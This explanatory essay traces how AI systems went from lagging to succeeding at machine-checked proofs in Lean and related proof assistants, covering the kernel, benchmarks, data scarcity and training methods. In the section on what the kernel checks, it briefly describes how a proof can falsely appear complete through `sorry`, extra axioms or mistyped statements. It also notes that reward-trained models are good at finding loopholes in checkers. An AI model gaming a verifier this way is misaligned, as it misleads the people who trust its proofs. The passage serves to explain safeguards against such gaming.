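# Why generative models lagged at formal mathematical proof, and whether they caught up gradually or through one key insight

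## What a formal proof is and how a program looks for one

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a logical language so exact that a computer can check every step. Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images and code, and until about 2024 they were much worse at formal proofs than at these other tasks. Formal proofs are now among their strongest results. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a machine-checked proof of that 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had found the proof with the AI model Claude. The question is why these models lagged for so long, and whether they caught up through one key insight or many smaller gains.

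Most mathematics is still informal. An informal proof is written in ordinary prose and symbols for other people to check. It leaves out whatever a trained reader can supply, which keeps it short but also lets mistakes through. In *Lean*, Leo de Moura (2026) describes how the mathematician Terence Tao found a bug in one of his own papers when software rejected a step. The step required n − 3 to be greater than zero, but Tao had only that n was greater than 2, which allows n = 3. A human reader would probably have missed the error. Tao added a footnote to the published paper.

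A proof assistant is a program in which people write formal proofs and have the computer check them. The ones that matter here are Isabelle, Metamath and Lean. Formal proofs used to take a lot of work to write. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) notes that landmark projects such as the formal proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture took several PhD-years of expert labour. Most of the discussion below is about Lean because AI developers settled on it. According to de Moura, Lean's chief architect, every AI system that had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal proofs by March 2026 had used Lean.

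### A four-line proof in Lean

Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Quantifiers and Equality*, a chapter of the standard textbook, proves that the sum of two even numbers is even. Here is the same theorem with its proof as a list of commands:

```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat) (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h1
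  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h2
  exists m + n
  rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]
```

`Nat` means the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `∃` means "there is". The first line defines a number as even if it is twice some natural number. The theorem takes two assumptions, `h1` and `h2`, and states that `a + b` is even. The word `by` opens the proof. Each of the four lines after it is a tactic, a command that turns the current goal into simpler goals or closes it.

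| Tactic | Goal before | Goal after | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := h1` | `IsEven (a + b)` | `IsEven (a + b)` | `hm : a = 2 * m` |
| `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := h2` | `IsEven (a + b)` | `IsEven (a + b)` | `hn : b = 2 * n` |
| `exists m + n` | `IsEven (a + b)` | `a + b = 2 * (m + n)` | none |
| `rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]` | `a + b = 2 * (m + n)` | no goals left | none |

The first two tactics unpack the assumptions that `a` and `b` are even, giving numbers `m` and `n` with `a = 2 * m` and `b = 2 * n`. The third tactic, the only one that requires an idea, supplies `m + n` as the number whose double is `a + b`. The last tactic rewrites the goal, replacing `a` with `2 * m` and `b` with `2 * n`, then using the library theorem `Nat.mul_add` to multiply out the right-hand side. Both sides are now `2 * m + 2 * n`, so Lean closes the goal.

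An informal proof would fit in one line: if a = 2m and b = 2n, then a + b = 2(m + n). The formal version is longer, but unlike paper, the editor displays the available facts and the remaining goals at every line. Mathematics in Lean's *Introduction* demonstrates this with a similar proof. A program that writes proofs can read the same display.

`Nat.mul_add` comes with Lean itself. For anything more advanced, people draw on Mathlib, the main shared library of formal mathematics in Lean. *Introduction to Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, puts it at about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. Someone who needs a prime number above 100 cites Mathlib's theorem that there are infinitely many primes by name and adjusts the result to fit, rather than proving the theorem again. Much of the skill in writing Lean is therefore finding the right theorem to cite, which researchers treat as a separate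 problem called premise selection.

### What the kernel checks

Tactics are instructions for building a proof term, which the *Tactics* chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4 describes as a single expression that represents the whole argument. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type of data in a programming language, and a proof of the statement as an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel checks a proof by checking that the expression has the right type, which is routine work.

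Everything outside the kernel can contain errors without letting a false theorem through. A tactic may have a bug, and an AI model may write nonsense, but if the resulting term has the wrong type, the kernel rejects it. De Moura shows this with the statement that 3 is odd, meaning that 3 = 2k + 1 for some k. Lean accepts the proof that uses k = 1 and rejects the one that uses k = 2, regardless of who or what proposed the number. The kernel itself could have a bug, which is one reason several independently written kernels exist.

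The kernel does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. If someone mistypes the definition above, writing `1 * b` instead of `2 * b`, every number counts as "even". The same four tactics still work, and the kernel accepts a theorem called `even_plus_even` that has nothing to do with even numbers. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated-looking statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, and prove something else. A user can even redefine the natural numbers so that a statement only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

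A proof can also look complete when it is unfinished. The command `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, and a user can declare a new, possibly false axiom and build on it. One Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so both tricks are easy to expose. For untrusted work, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes more than one kernel. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. A practical reason, which de Moura quotes from Tao, is that a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted is very good at finding any loophole in the checker.

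To accept a formal proof, readers need to trust only a small kernel and a statement that people have read carefully. For famous problems, people have often checked the statement already, since Mathlib's maintainers have vetted the library's statements of several of them, including the Riemann hypothesis.

### Programs that search for proofs

Checking a proof is mechanical, unlike finding one. People have been writing programs to find proofs since the 1950s. In 1954 Martin Davis programmed a vacuum-tube computer in Princeton with a method for deciding statements about adding whole numbers. He later described the program's great triumph as proving that the sum of two even numbers is even.

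That program was an early symbolic prover, meaning it searched for proofs by fixed logical rules and did not learn from examples. Modern symbolic provers such as E and Vampire start from a set of axioms and keep deriving consequences until they reach a proof or a refutation, or run out of time. They often run out of time because, as Li and colleagues note, harder problems have a vast space of possible deductions. Symbolic methods are still very useful for narrow classes of problems, and proof assistants package many of them as tactics. Lean's `omega`, for example, proves goals in linear whole-number arithmetic and could replace the last line of the proof above.

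In a learned prover, a trained neural network proposes the proof steps or writes the whole proof. Since about 2020 the network has usually been a language model, which takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece (a word, a symbol or a fragment of one). To write, a program picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The network calculates the probabilities using millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To set these numbers, a training program gives the network the beginning of an existing text, compares the network's probabilities with the piece that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that piece more probable. After enough repetitions, the network produces likely continuations of the kinds of text in its training data.

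When a program writes a proof this way, it calculates how probable the text is but doesn't check whether it is true. It also picks each piece partly by chance, so the same request can produce a different proof each time.

GPT-f, which Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever built at OpenAI in 2020, applied the idea to single proof steps. Each training example paired a goal with the step that an existing proof took from there, so that the model would learn to write a plausible next step for a new goal. A search program then has to turn the model's suggestions into a proof, roughly as follows. The program gives the model the current goal and collects several suggested tactics. It runs each one in the proof assistant and discards any that produce an error. Each of the others leads to a new state with its own remaining goals, and the program adds that state to a list. It then picks the most promising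 state on the list and repeats the process until some state has no goals left or the search reaches a set limit. To pick the most promising state, GPT-f used a second learned score, which estimated how likely the prover was to finish from a given goal.

A model might begin the proof of the even-number theorem with the wrong move, `exists a`. Lean accepts it because it is legal, and returns the new goal `a + b = 2 * a`, which is false unless `a` and `b` are equal. Since Lean gives no error message, the search may spend a long time on a goal that nobody can prove.

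The other kind of learned prover writes the entire proof before submitting it. Baldur, a 2023 system for Isabelle, worked this way. For the theorem above, such a model would write all four tactics before Lean ran any of them, and Lean would then accept the proof or return an error. Baldur could also write a repaired version of a failed proof. This design needs no search program and makes far fewer calls to the proof assistant. But the model doesn't see the actual proof state after each step, as a step-by-step prover does, so it has to predict how each line will change the goal. One wrong prediction in line 3 can make every later line useless.

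The two designs were never entirely separate. Li and colleagues describe a method called DSP, in which a language model drafts an informal proof and then turns it into a formal outline with gaps, which symbolic provers fill. By 2026 the designs had largely merged, because a general-purpose model working as an agent can write a long stretch of Lean, run it, read the errors and rewrite the part that failed. The division of labour with the proof assistant did not change. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) assigns exploration and conjecture to the AI and verification to Lean.

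### Counting attempts, and the usual tests

Because a learned prover gives different answers on different tries, its score depends on how many tries it gets. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved when a system is allowed k attempts at each. One accepted proof among the k is enough. If a model has a 1% chance of proving some theorem on a single attempt, its chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To estimate pass@k without too much noise, researchers often make a larger number of attempts n at each problem, count the successes c, and compute

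pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n include at least one success. Averaging over all the problems gives the score.

For informal proofs, a high pass@k can make a system look better than it is, because somebody still has to find the one good proof among 99 bad ones. In formal proof, the kernel finds it with almost no computation, so a success on the hundredth try is as good as one on the first, apart from the computation spent on the extra tries. However, two systems with the same pass@k can differ enormously in how much computation they used, because one "attempt" by a whole-proof model is a single piece of writing, while one "attempt" by a step-by-step prover may be a search through thousands of tactics.

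miniF2F is one of three collections of problems that come up repeatedly. OpenAI researchers released it in 2021, and it contains 488 formal statements of school and early undergraduate mathematics, half for development and half for the final test. Many come from competitions, ranging from American high-school contests to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the rest are textbook-style algebra and number theory. The same problems are available in several proof assistants, so researchers can compare systems that use different ones.

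PutnamBench, from 2024, is harder. It contains more than 600 problems from the William Lowell Putnam competition, a yearly twelve-problem exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, and covers university subjects such as analysis, linear algebra and abstract algebra. Both collections supply only the statements, and the system has to produce the proofs. They depend on people having translated each problem correctly. A mistake can make a statement false, and therefore unprovable, or so weak that proving it means little.

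The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six new problems over two days in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Because the problems are new, no model can have been trained on their solutions. Human contestants write informal proofs, and markers give each one between 0 and 7 points. An AI system can also write informal proofs for the markers, or someone can translate the problems into Lean and let the system answer with formal proofs. Lean's kernel either accepts or rejects a formal proof, so there is no partial credit.

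## How far formal proof trailed prose, code, images and games

By May 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write short news articles that readers could not reliably tell from real ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a test in which people in the United States read articles of about 200 words and judged which ones a machine had written. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was the same for articles of about 500 words. Accuracy rose to 88% when a deliberately bad model wrote the longer articles, so the task was possible.

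That September, Polu and Sutskever (2020) tested GPT-f, their step-by-step prover, in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*. They trained it on Metamath's main library, which held about 38,000 proofs, and kept back about 1,000 theorems for the final test. GPT-f proved 56.22% of these, while the best earlier system had managed 21.16%. To reach that rate, the prover ran 32 separate searches per theorem. Each search explored up to 256 goals, and the model suggested 32 steps for each goal, for a maximum of about 262,000 suggestions per theorem.

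GPT-f also found 23 proofs shorter than the library's own, and the Metamath community accepted them. As far as Polu and Sutskever could tell, no deep-learning system (one built on large neural networks) had contributed to a formal library before. Still, GPT-f failed on almost half of a set of theorems that people had already proved. Polu and Sutskever listed areas in which neural networks had succeeded over the previous decade, including vision, translation, speech, image generation and robotics, and observed that reasoning was missing. The possible exceptions they named were AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, in 2016, and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in 2017.

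### The gap in 2021 and 2022

Code is the most useful comparison, because a computer can check programs as well as proofs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., July 2021) tested Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. The test, HumanEval, had 164 hand-written programming problems. A solution counted only if it passed the problem's automatic tests, about eight on average. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

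The first scores on miniF2F, the collection of school and early undergraduate problems, came a month later. *MiniF2F* (2021) reports that a Lean version of GPT-f proved 24.6% in one attempt and 29.2% in eight. Each GPT-f attempt was a search of up to 128 goals with 16 suggestions for each, or up to about 2,000 suggestions in all, while Codex wrote one program per attempt, so their similar one-attempt scores aren't directly comparable.

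*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, February 2022) reported that OpenAI's next prover scored higher, with 29.6% on miniF2F's test half in one attempt and 36.6% in 64. Going from one attempt to 64 added seven percentage points, while 100 samples had added more than forty for Codex. Polu and colleagues wrote that deep learning had not yet been as successful in planning and symbolic reasoning as in language, vision and image generation, except in two-player games. They thought their models' main limitation was an inability to chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

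OpenAI's announcement, *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), described the prover as "very far from best-student performance". The announcement reported a score of 41.2% on the half of miniF2F meant for development. On the test half, the prover scored 34.5%, also with eight attempts.

Within four months of that announcement, researchers published strong results in code and images. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated where DeepMind's AlphaCode would have placed in ten contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. On average, about 54% of entrants did better. In May, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) tested Google's image generator Imagen against real photographs. Raters saw a photograph beside an image Imagen had made from its caption, and picked the one that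 looked more real. They picked Imagen's 39.5% of the time, where 50% would be parity. Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 for how well its images matched the captions, and the real photographs scored 91.9.

### The record from 2020 to 2026

In November 2022, Meta AI's *Teaching AI advanced mathematical reasoning* announced that the company's prover, HyperTree Proof Search, had improved on the miniF2F record by 20 percent and solved ten Olympiad problems, five times as many as any earlier AI system.

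The first medal-level score came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together earned 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for silver. AlphaProof, which combined a language model with search methods from game-playing programs, wrote its proofs in Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry in a symbolic language of its own. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts had first translated the problems for both systems.

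A year later, AI systems reached gold with both formal and informal proofs. Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, earned gold and ByteDance's Seed Prover earned silver, both with formal proofs in Lean, according to the timeline of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. OpenAI and Google reached gold with informal proofs, using general reasoning models.

Scores on the standard collections also rose. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from 2025, proved 82.4% of miniF2F's test half with 32 attempts per problem. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported 93.0% for its largest model, but that model solved only 93 of the 672 problems then in PutnamBench, or about 14%. Both of its scores were records for provers with publicly available weights that do not correct their own failed proofs, though other systems scored higher. AxiomProver, a closed system from the startup Axiom, was far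 ahead on Putnam-type problems and solved eight of the twelve in the latest Putnam competition.

Part of a high miniF2F score such as the 93% may also come from familiarity with the particular problem statements, which have been public since 2021. Leang and colleagues rewrote the problems into variants, such as simplified, generalised or reformulated versions, and every prover they tested scored lower on them.

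First Proof, an independent project, avoids this difficulty by having working mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but whose solutions have never appeared online. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes the second batch of ten problems. The organisers tested four AI systems built on models that were public by 28 May 2026, and experts refereed the solutions for correctness and writing quality. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

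Counting a problem as solved if any of the four systems succeeds overstates their ability, as pass@k does for informal proofs, and ten problems are a small sample. But First Proof reports the systems' failures, whereas most of the public evidence, as Tao says, consists of announced successes.

By then AI systems were also settling open problems. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In July someone submitted a formal version to a public Lean leaderboard. It was 1.2 million lines long and written with human help.

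| Date | Result | Kind of proof |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-f proves 56.2% of held-out Metamath theorems | Formal |
| August 2021 | miniF2F: 29.2% (GPT-f in Lean, 8 attempts) | Formal |
| February 2022 | miniF2F: 36.6% (OpenAI's next prover, 64 attempts) | Formal |
| November 2022 | miniF2F: record improved by 20 percent (HyperTree Proof Search) | Formal |
| July 2024 | Olympiad silver (AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2) | Formal |
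| 2025 | miniF2F: 82.4% (DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 32 attempts) | Formal |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold (Aristotle) | Formal |
| July 2025 | Olympiad gold (OpenAI and Google) | Informal |
| Winter 2025–26 | 8 of 12 problems in the Putnam competition (AxiomProver) | Formal |
| May 2026 | Nine Erdős problems proved (AlphaProof Nexus) | Formal |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture disproved (OpenAI) | Informal, with a formal version in July |
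| Mid-2026 | First Proof, second batch: 7 of 10 research problems | Informal |
| June 2026 | miniF2F: 93.0%; PutnamBench: 93 of 672 (Pythagoras-Prover) | Formal |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem, proved in the 1990s, formalised in Lean (Anthropic) | Formal |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis proved (Levent Alpöge and Claude), certified by the Lean and Mathlib communities | Formal |

Jiang and colleagues warn against comparing such scores directly, because the systems used different libraries, computing budgets and human translations of the problems. The table is more reliable for showing when AI systems first reached a level than for measuring the gap between two rows.

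Formal and informal proof both caught up on school olympiad problems in July 2025. On research problems, informal proof caught up in May 2026, with the unit distance result and the models that First Proof tested. Formal proof caught up on research problems between May 2026, when Google DeepMind announced proofs of nine problems from Erdős's list of open questions, and November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

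These dates are for the best systems, and most users had to wait longer. In August 2025, a month after the gold-medal results, *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2025) still described formal mathematics as significantly harder for language models than code, and asked why. That was a fair description of the tools most people could use. Harmonic, for instance, did not release Aristotle until October.

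### Whether the comparison was fair

People judged prose and images much more leniently than a proof assistant checks a proof. Imagen's raters only had to decide which picture looked more real. GPT-3's news articles contained factual errors because the model had no access to the facts behind the headlines, yet readers still took many of them for human work. Polu and Sutskever found that even when GPT-f's suggestions were wrong, it had generally picked the right theorem to apply, and people could often fix the rest easily. Metamath still rejects such a step, although an essay with a flaw of that size would pass as good.

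GPT-3's performance depended heavily on the standard it had to meet. Readers could barely tell its articles from journalism, but it solved 0% of HumanEval, where a program had to work. It was also bad at informal mathematics. *MiniF2F* reports that GPT-3, working informally, scored 6.0% on algebra and 3.9% on number theory, while GPT-f scored 51.4% and 41.7% in Lean. This comparison favours GPT-f, because a formal statement usually contains the answer, which GPT-3 had to find, and because Lean's tactics did much of the calculation. Even so, it is hard to blame the formal language for the lag when a much larger model did worse without it. In 2021 language models were bad at any task that required exact reasoning, which prose and images mostly did not require.

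Difficulty also distorted the comparison. Chen and colleagues describe some HumanEval problems as comparable to simple software interview questions, whereas much of miniF2F comes from contests for the best school students. The provers did far better on more routine mathematics. The prover that scored 36.6% on miniF2F in 2022 also proved 76.3% of held-out theorems from Mathlib, with the same 64 attempts. That is close to the 70.2% that Codex reached on HumanEval with 100 samples, although each of the prover's attempts was again a whole search. Many of the library theorems were easy. In one training run, the proofs the prover found averaged only four or five steps.

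The choice of proof assistant mattered even more. In 2021, GPT-f scored 24.6% on miniF2F's contest problems in Lean but only 1.3% in Metamath. Metamath has no high-level tactics, so a prover has to write out every small step. Polu and Sutskever counted an average of 93 steps to prove a nine-digit division, which other proof assistants generally do with one tactic.

Even so, formal proof trailed code on hard problems with strict marking. By March 2022, AlphaCode was in the middle of the field on Codeforces, which also sets contest problems and rejects wrong answers, while OpenAI's prover was solving a challenging olympiad problem only occasionally.

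### Few people and little money

Part of the lag may have come from a lack of effort. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, February 2022) records a disagreement between the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, about whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano noted that investment in theorem proving "has historically been low" and that the field had relatively little economic impact. He was arguing that an AI gold would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because theorem proving was not one of them. He was not trying to explain the lag.

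OpenAI's paper on Codex, its code-writing model, has 58 authors, while its GPT-f paper has two and its 2022 prover paper has six. Codex had up to 12 billion parameters, and both provers had fewer than one billion. Keeping the provers small was partly a sensible choice, because Polu and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation, more attempts by a small model often beat fewer attempts by a large one.

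Money and people came later to formal proof. Lean FRO was founded in July 2023, and according to its timeline, the first startup based on Lean was Harmonic, which launched in June 2024. In July 2025 Alex Gerko donated $10 million, half to Lean FRO and half to a new organisation for Mathlib. Axiom launched that October, and another Lean startup, Pramaana Labs, announced $27 million in funding in June 2026.

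Christiano had written that an early gold would be significant evidence that AI progress depends more on "sociological facts and engineering effort" than on steadily scaling up models. When the golds came in July 2025, he confirmed that the prediction had come true. That supports the argument from low investment, but much of the new money came after AlphaProof's silver, so it may have been as much a result of success as a cause of it. The golds won with informal proofs also came from companies that were spending heavily on reasoning in general, and had little to do with the budget for theorem proving. More money could not have quickly removed every obstacle in 2022, when there were still too few formal proofs to train on. Low investment probably made the lag longer, but it doesn't explain why proof was harder to begin with.

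Most of formal proof's apparent lag behind prose and images came from a stricter standard, since prose and image systems didn't have to be exactly right. The lag behind code was real but shorter than it looked. AlphaCode reached the middle of the field in programming contests in March 2022, and AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached Olympiad silver in July 2024, a little over two years later. That gap probably overstates the delay, because only about a quarter of Olympiad contestants, who are already their countries' best students, win silver or gold.

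The first Olympiad gold for an AI system came eight years after AlphaGo beat the world's top Go player. This lag is the hardest to dismiss, because a Go program either wins or loses, so lenient judging cannot explain its success.

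## Too few formal proofs to learn from

In 2020 a learned prover still had to learn mainly from the very few formal proofs that people had written, whereas a Go program can make new training games by playing against itself.

*Llemma* (Azerbayev, Paster and colleagues, 2023) lists the text gathered to train a language model for mathematics and gives its size in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

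| Kind of text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| General prose | 300 billion |
| General code | 59 billion |
| Research papers | 29 billion |
| Mathematical web pages | 15 billion |
| Isabelle | 1.09 billion |
| Lean | 0.29 billion |
| Coq (another proof assistant) | 0.28 billion |

For every token of Lean, they had about 100 tokens of research papers, 200 of general code and 1,000 of general prose. Isabelle's users had written more formal proofs than Lean's, and have published many of them in the Archive of Formal Proofs since 2004. Metamath's main library held only about 38,000 proofs when GPT-f was trained on it.

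Mathlib has grown since then, but it is still small. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) put it at 2.36 million lines in November 2026. At around 50 characters a line, that is a little over 100 megabytes, whereas OpenAI trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python in 2021. Projects outside Mathlib didn't add much. *LEAN-GitHub* (2024) extracted 28,597 theorems from 147 Lean projects found on the web.

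### Examples in the wrong version of Lean

Much of the Lean code on the web was also out of date. Mathlib's contributors began the library in Lean 3, and *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) warned that the next version would not be backward compatible with Lean 3. Volunteers translated the whole library into Lean 4, and a stable release of Lean 4 followed in September 2023.

The old Lean 3 code stayed online, and language models kept learning outdated syntax from it. In Lean 3, the even-number proof from earlier would have needed `begin` and `end` around its tactics, commas between them, and `nat` in place of `Nat`. A model that used this syntax in Lean 4 got an error, even if the idea behind its proof was sound. *TheoremLlama* (2024) reports that GPT-4 wrote Lean 3 proofs even when clearly told to use Lean 4, probably because its training data contained so much Lean 3. *Challenges and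 Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) shows OpenAI's o3-mini making the same mistake a year later.

Smaller changes still break Lean code frequently. Mathlib's maintainers often rename or generalise theorems, and *Growing Mathlib* (2025) warns that code written for one version may not compile with a newer one. *FormalRx* (2026) describes a competition problem that stopped compiling because it used `Complex.abs`, an outdated name for the absolute value of a complex number.

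### What a formal proof costs to write

People could have written more formal proofs, but the work is slow. One measure of the extra writing is the de Bruijn factor:

de Bruijn factor = length of the formal proof / length of the informal proof.

N. G. de Bruijn, who created Automath, an early system for formal proofs, thought a formal proof might be 10 or 20 times as long as the ordinary text it translates. He noticed that this ratio stayed constant as a translator worked through a book. Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, measured ratios of 3.7, 3.1 and 4.1 for three texts, after compressing both versions so that long names and blank space would not distort the result. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) still describes 4 as typical and 10 as not unusual. Its own formal proof was slightly shorter than the original paper, because an earlier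 project had already formalised the background and Isabelle's automation filled in many steps.

Without that background, the factor can be much higher. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), about 240 lines of mathematics became 650 lines of Lean, but arguments that needed new supporting lemmas could grow tenfold. A reader of Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported factors of around 1,000 for proofs about Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Proof length also depends on the formal language. Polu and colleagues found that Lean proofs were typically ten times shorter than Metamath proofs.

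Programmers write code because they need it to run, so training data for code models accumulated as a by-product. In 2020, formalising a published proof took several times as much writing as the original and only established a theorem that colleagues already accepted, so few people produced formal proofs. Wiedijk guessed that people would start using proof assistants for serious work once the ratio of formal to original length fell below some threshold.

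Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much work formalisation can take. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began leading a project to formalise a proof of it in Lean. Spektrum's *Lean-Beweisprüfer* gives the budget as £1 million over five years. Even with that budget, the project's first aim was only to reduce the theorem to results already known in the 1980s.

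### Proofs that hide how people found them

Even a much larger library would have left out where the ideas in a proof come from, which a prover needs to learn. In *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (2026), the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers argues that much of the mathematical literature hides this. Definitions and lemmas appear without explanation, and their use becomes clear only later. Gowers considers this a problem both for students learning to do research and for AI systems that train on the literature. He calls a proof "motivated" if its presentation makes the origin of its ideas clear.

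Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a simple example. The usual version takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. The result has a prime factor, and that factor can't be on the list. This is correct, but a reader may wonder why anyone would think of that number. A motivated version would start from the goal of finding a number that no prime on the list divides. A number one more than a multiple of a prime isn't divisible by that prime, so it is enough to find a number one more than a multiple of every prime on the list. The product plus 1 is the obvious choice.

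Formal libraries also omit how their proofs were found. A Lean proof contains the tactics that worked, but not why its author chose them or what the author tried first.

Gowers's answer is a database of motivated proofs in a structured format, which people will enter through an online platform. In March 2026 his group had a working but very preliminary prototype. AI systems had already won Olympiad gold in July 2025, so the database can't explain the catch-up. Developers had meanwhile found a substitute, the reasoning that models write before they answer. Leang and colleagues, for instance, trained their prover on this reasoning together with the finished proof, whenever both fitted into about 8,000 tokens. The reasoning records a route to the proof, but nobody selects it for explaining the ideas well.

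### Getting more examples from existing libraries

The easiest remedy was to extract more training data from the proofs people had already written. A step-by-step prover learns from pairs of goals and tactics, but a Lean file contains only the tactics, and the goals appear when Lean runs it. *LeanDojo* (2023) introduced a tool that runs a whole library and records every goal, the tactic that follows it, and the earlier theorems the tactic uses. The even-number proof would yield four training examples instead of one.

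The tool extracted 102,514 theorems and 213,067 tactics from the October 2023 version of Mathlib, or only about two tactics per theorem. The projects in *LEAN-GitHub* gave slightly more tactics from about a quarter as many theorems, because their proofs used longer sequences of tactics. An earlier method, PACT, from *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021), created extra training tasks from Lean's proof terms, such as predicting the next lemma. Training on these tasks significantly improved the prover.

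However, extraction cannot add new mathematics. A prover trained on every step in Mathlib still has no examples from the fields Mathlib leaves out.

### Translating informal mathematics

Informal mathematics was plentiful, so translating it automatically looked like the solution to the shortage of formal proofs. At a de Bruijn factor of four, the 29 billion tokens of research papers in the table would become more than 100 billion tokens of formal text, about 400 times the Lean that Azerbayev and colleagues had. That is an upper limit, because papers contain much besides proofs.

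In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, proposed autoformalization as a path to general reasoning. A system would translate the mathematical literature into formal language, practise proving the translated statements, and use what it learned to translate better. Yuhuai Wu, Szegedy and colleagues tested the translation step in 2022. According to Li and colleagues, Wu's team used the general language models PaLM and Codex, and gave them a few example translations in the prompt instead of retraining them. The models translated about a quarter of the competition problems perfectly into Isabelle. The researchers then had a prover attempt the translated statements and retrained it on the proofs it found, which raised its miniF2F score from 29.6% to 35.2%.

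They needed to translate only the statements because the prover supplied the proofs. But a mistranslated statement can still compile. Suppose a problem uses the fact that (n − 1) + 1 = n, and the translator declares n as a natural number. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The left side is then 1 when n is 0, which makes the statement false. Or suppose a problem assumes that 2x = 1, and the translator declares x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so Lean accepts a proof of any conclusion about x.

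The false statement only wastes computation. The trivial one causes more trouble, because its proof is accepted but teaches the model almost nothing about the original problem. In the tensor network project, some of the AI's proofs were valid, but the statements they proved no longer matched the intended ones.

By 2026 developers had built filters for such errors. Leang and colleagues had one model translate an informal problem into Lean, then had a model translate the Lean back into ordinary language, and discarded the statement if the two versions disagreed. A prover attempted each remaining statement twice, and the researchers kept the statement only if Lean accepted at least one proof. When a problem failed, another model wrote simpler variants aimed at the step that had caused the error. This process produced about 800,000 verified examples, roughly three times the number of human-written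 theorems and definitions that *Lean Census* counts in Mathlib.

This kind of filtering also removes true statements that are too hard for the current prover, which are the ones most useful for training it. A mistranslation can go undetected if the second model makes the opposite mistake when translating it back.

### Provers that make their own examples

Expert iteration makes up for the shortage of proofs, but not the shortage of formal statements. It starts with a list of formal statements, most of them without proofs. The prover attempts each one, and Lean checks the attempts. Developers add the successful proofs to the training data, retrain the prover and start again. Polu and colleagues showed in 2022 that a prover can solve increasingly hard problems this way without seeing human proofs of them, provided the statements vary enough in difficulty. AlphaProof later trained on millions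 of statements translated into Lean.

The method stalls when the next problems are too hard. If a prover succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts, 64 attempts have less than a 1% chance of producing a proof, and without a proof the prover learns nothing from the problem. Problems that it always solves don't teach it much either. In a related kind of training, Leang and colleagues made eight attempts at each problem and used only the problems with one to five successes.

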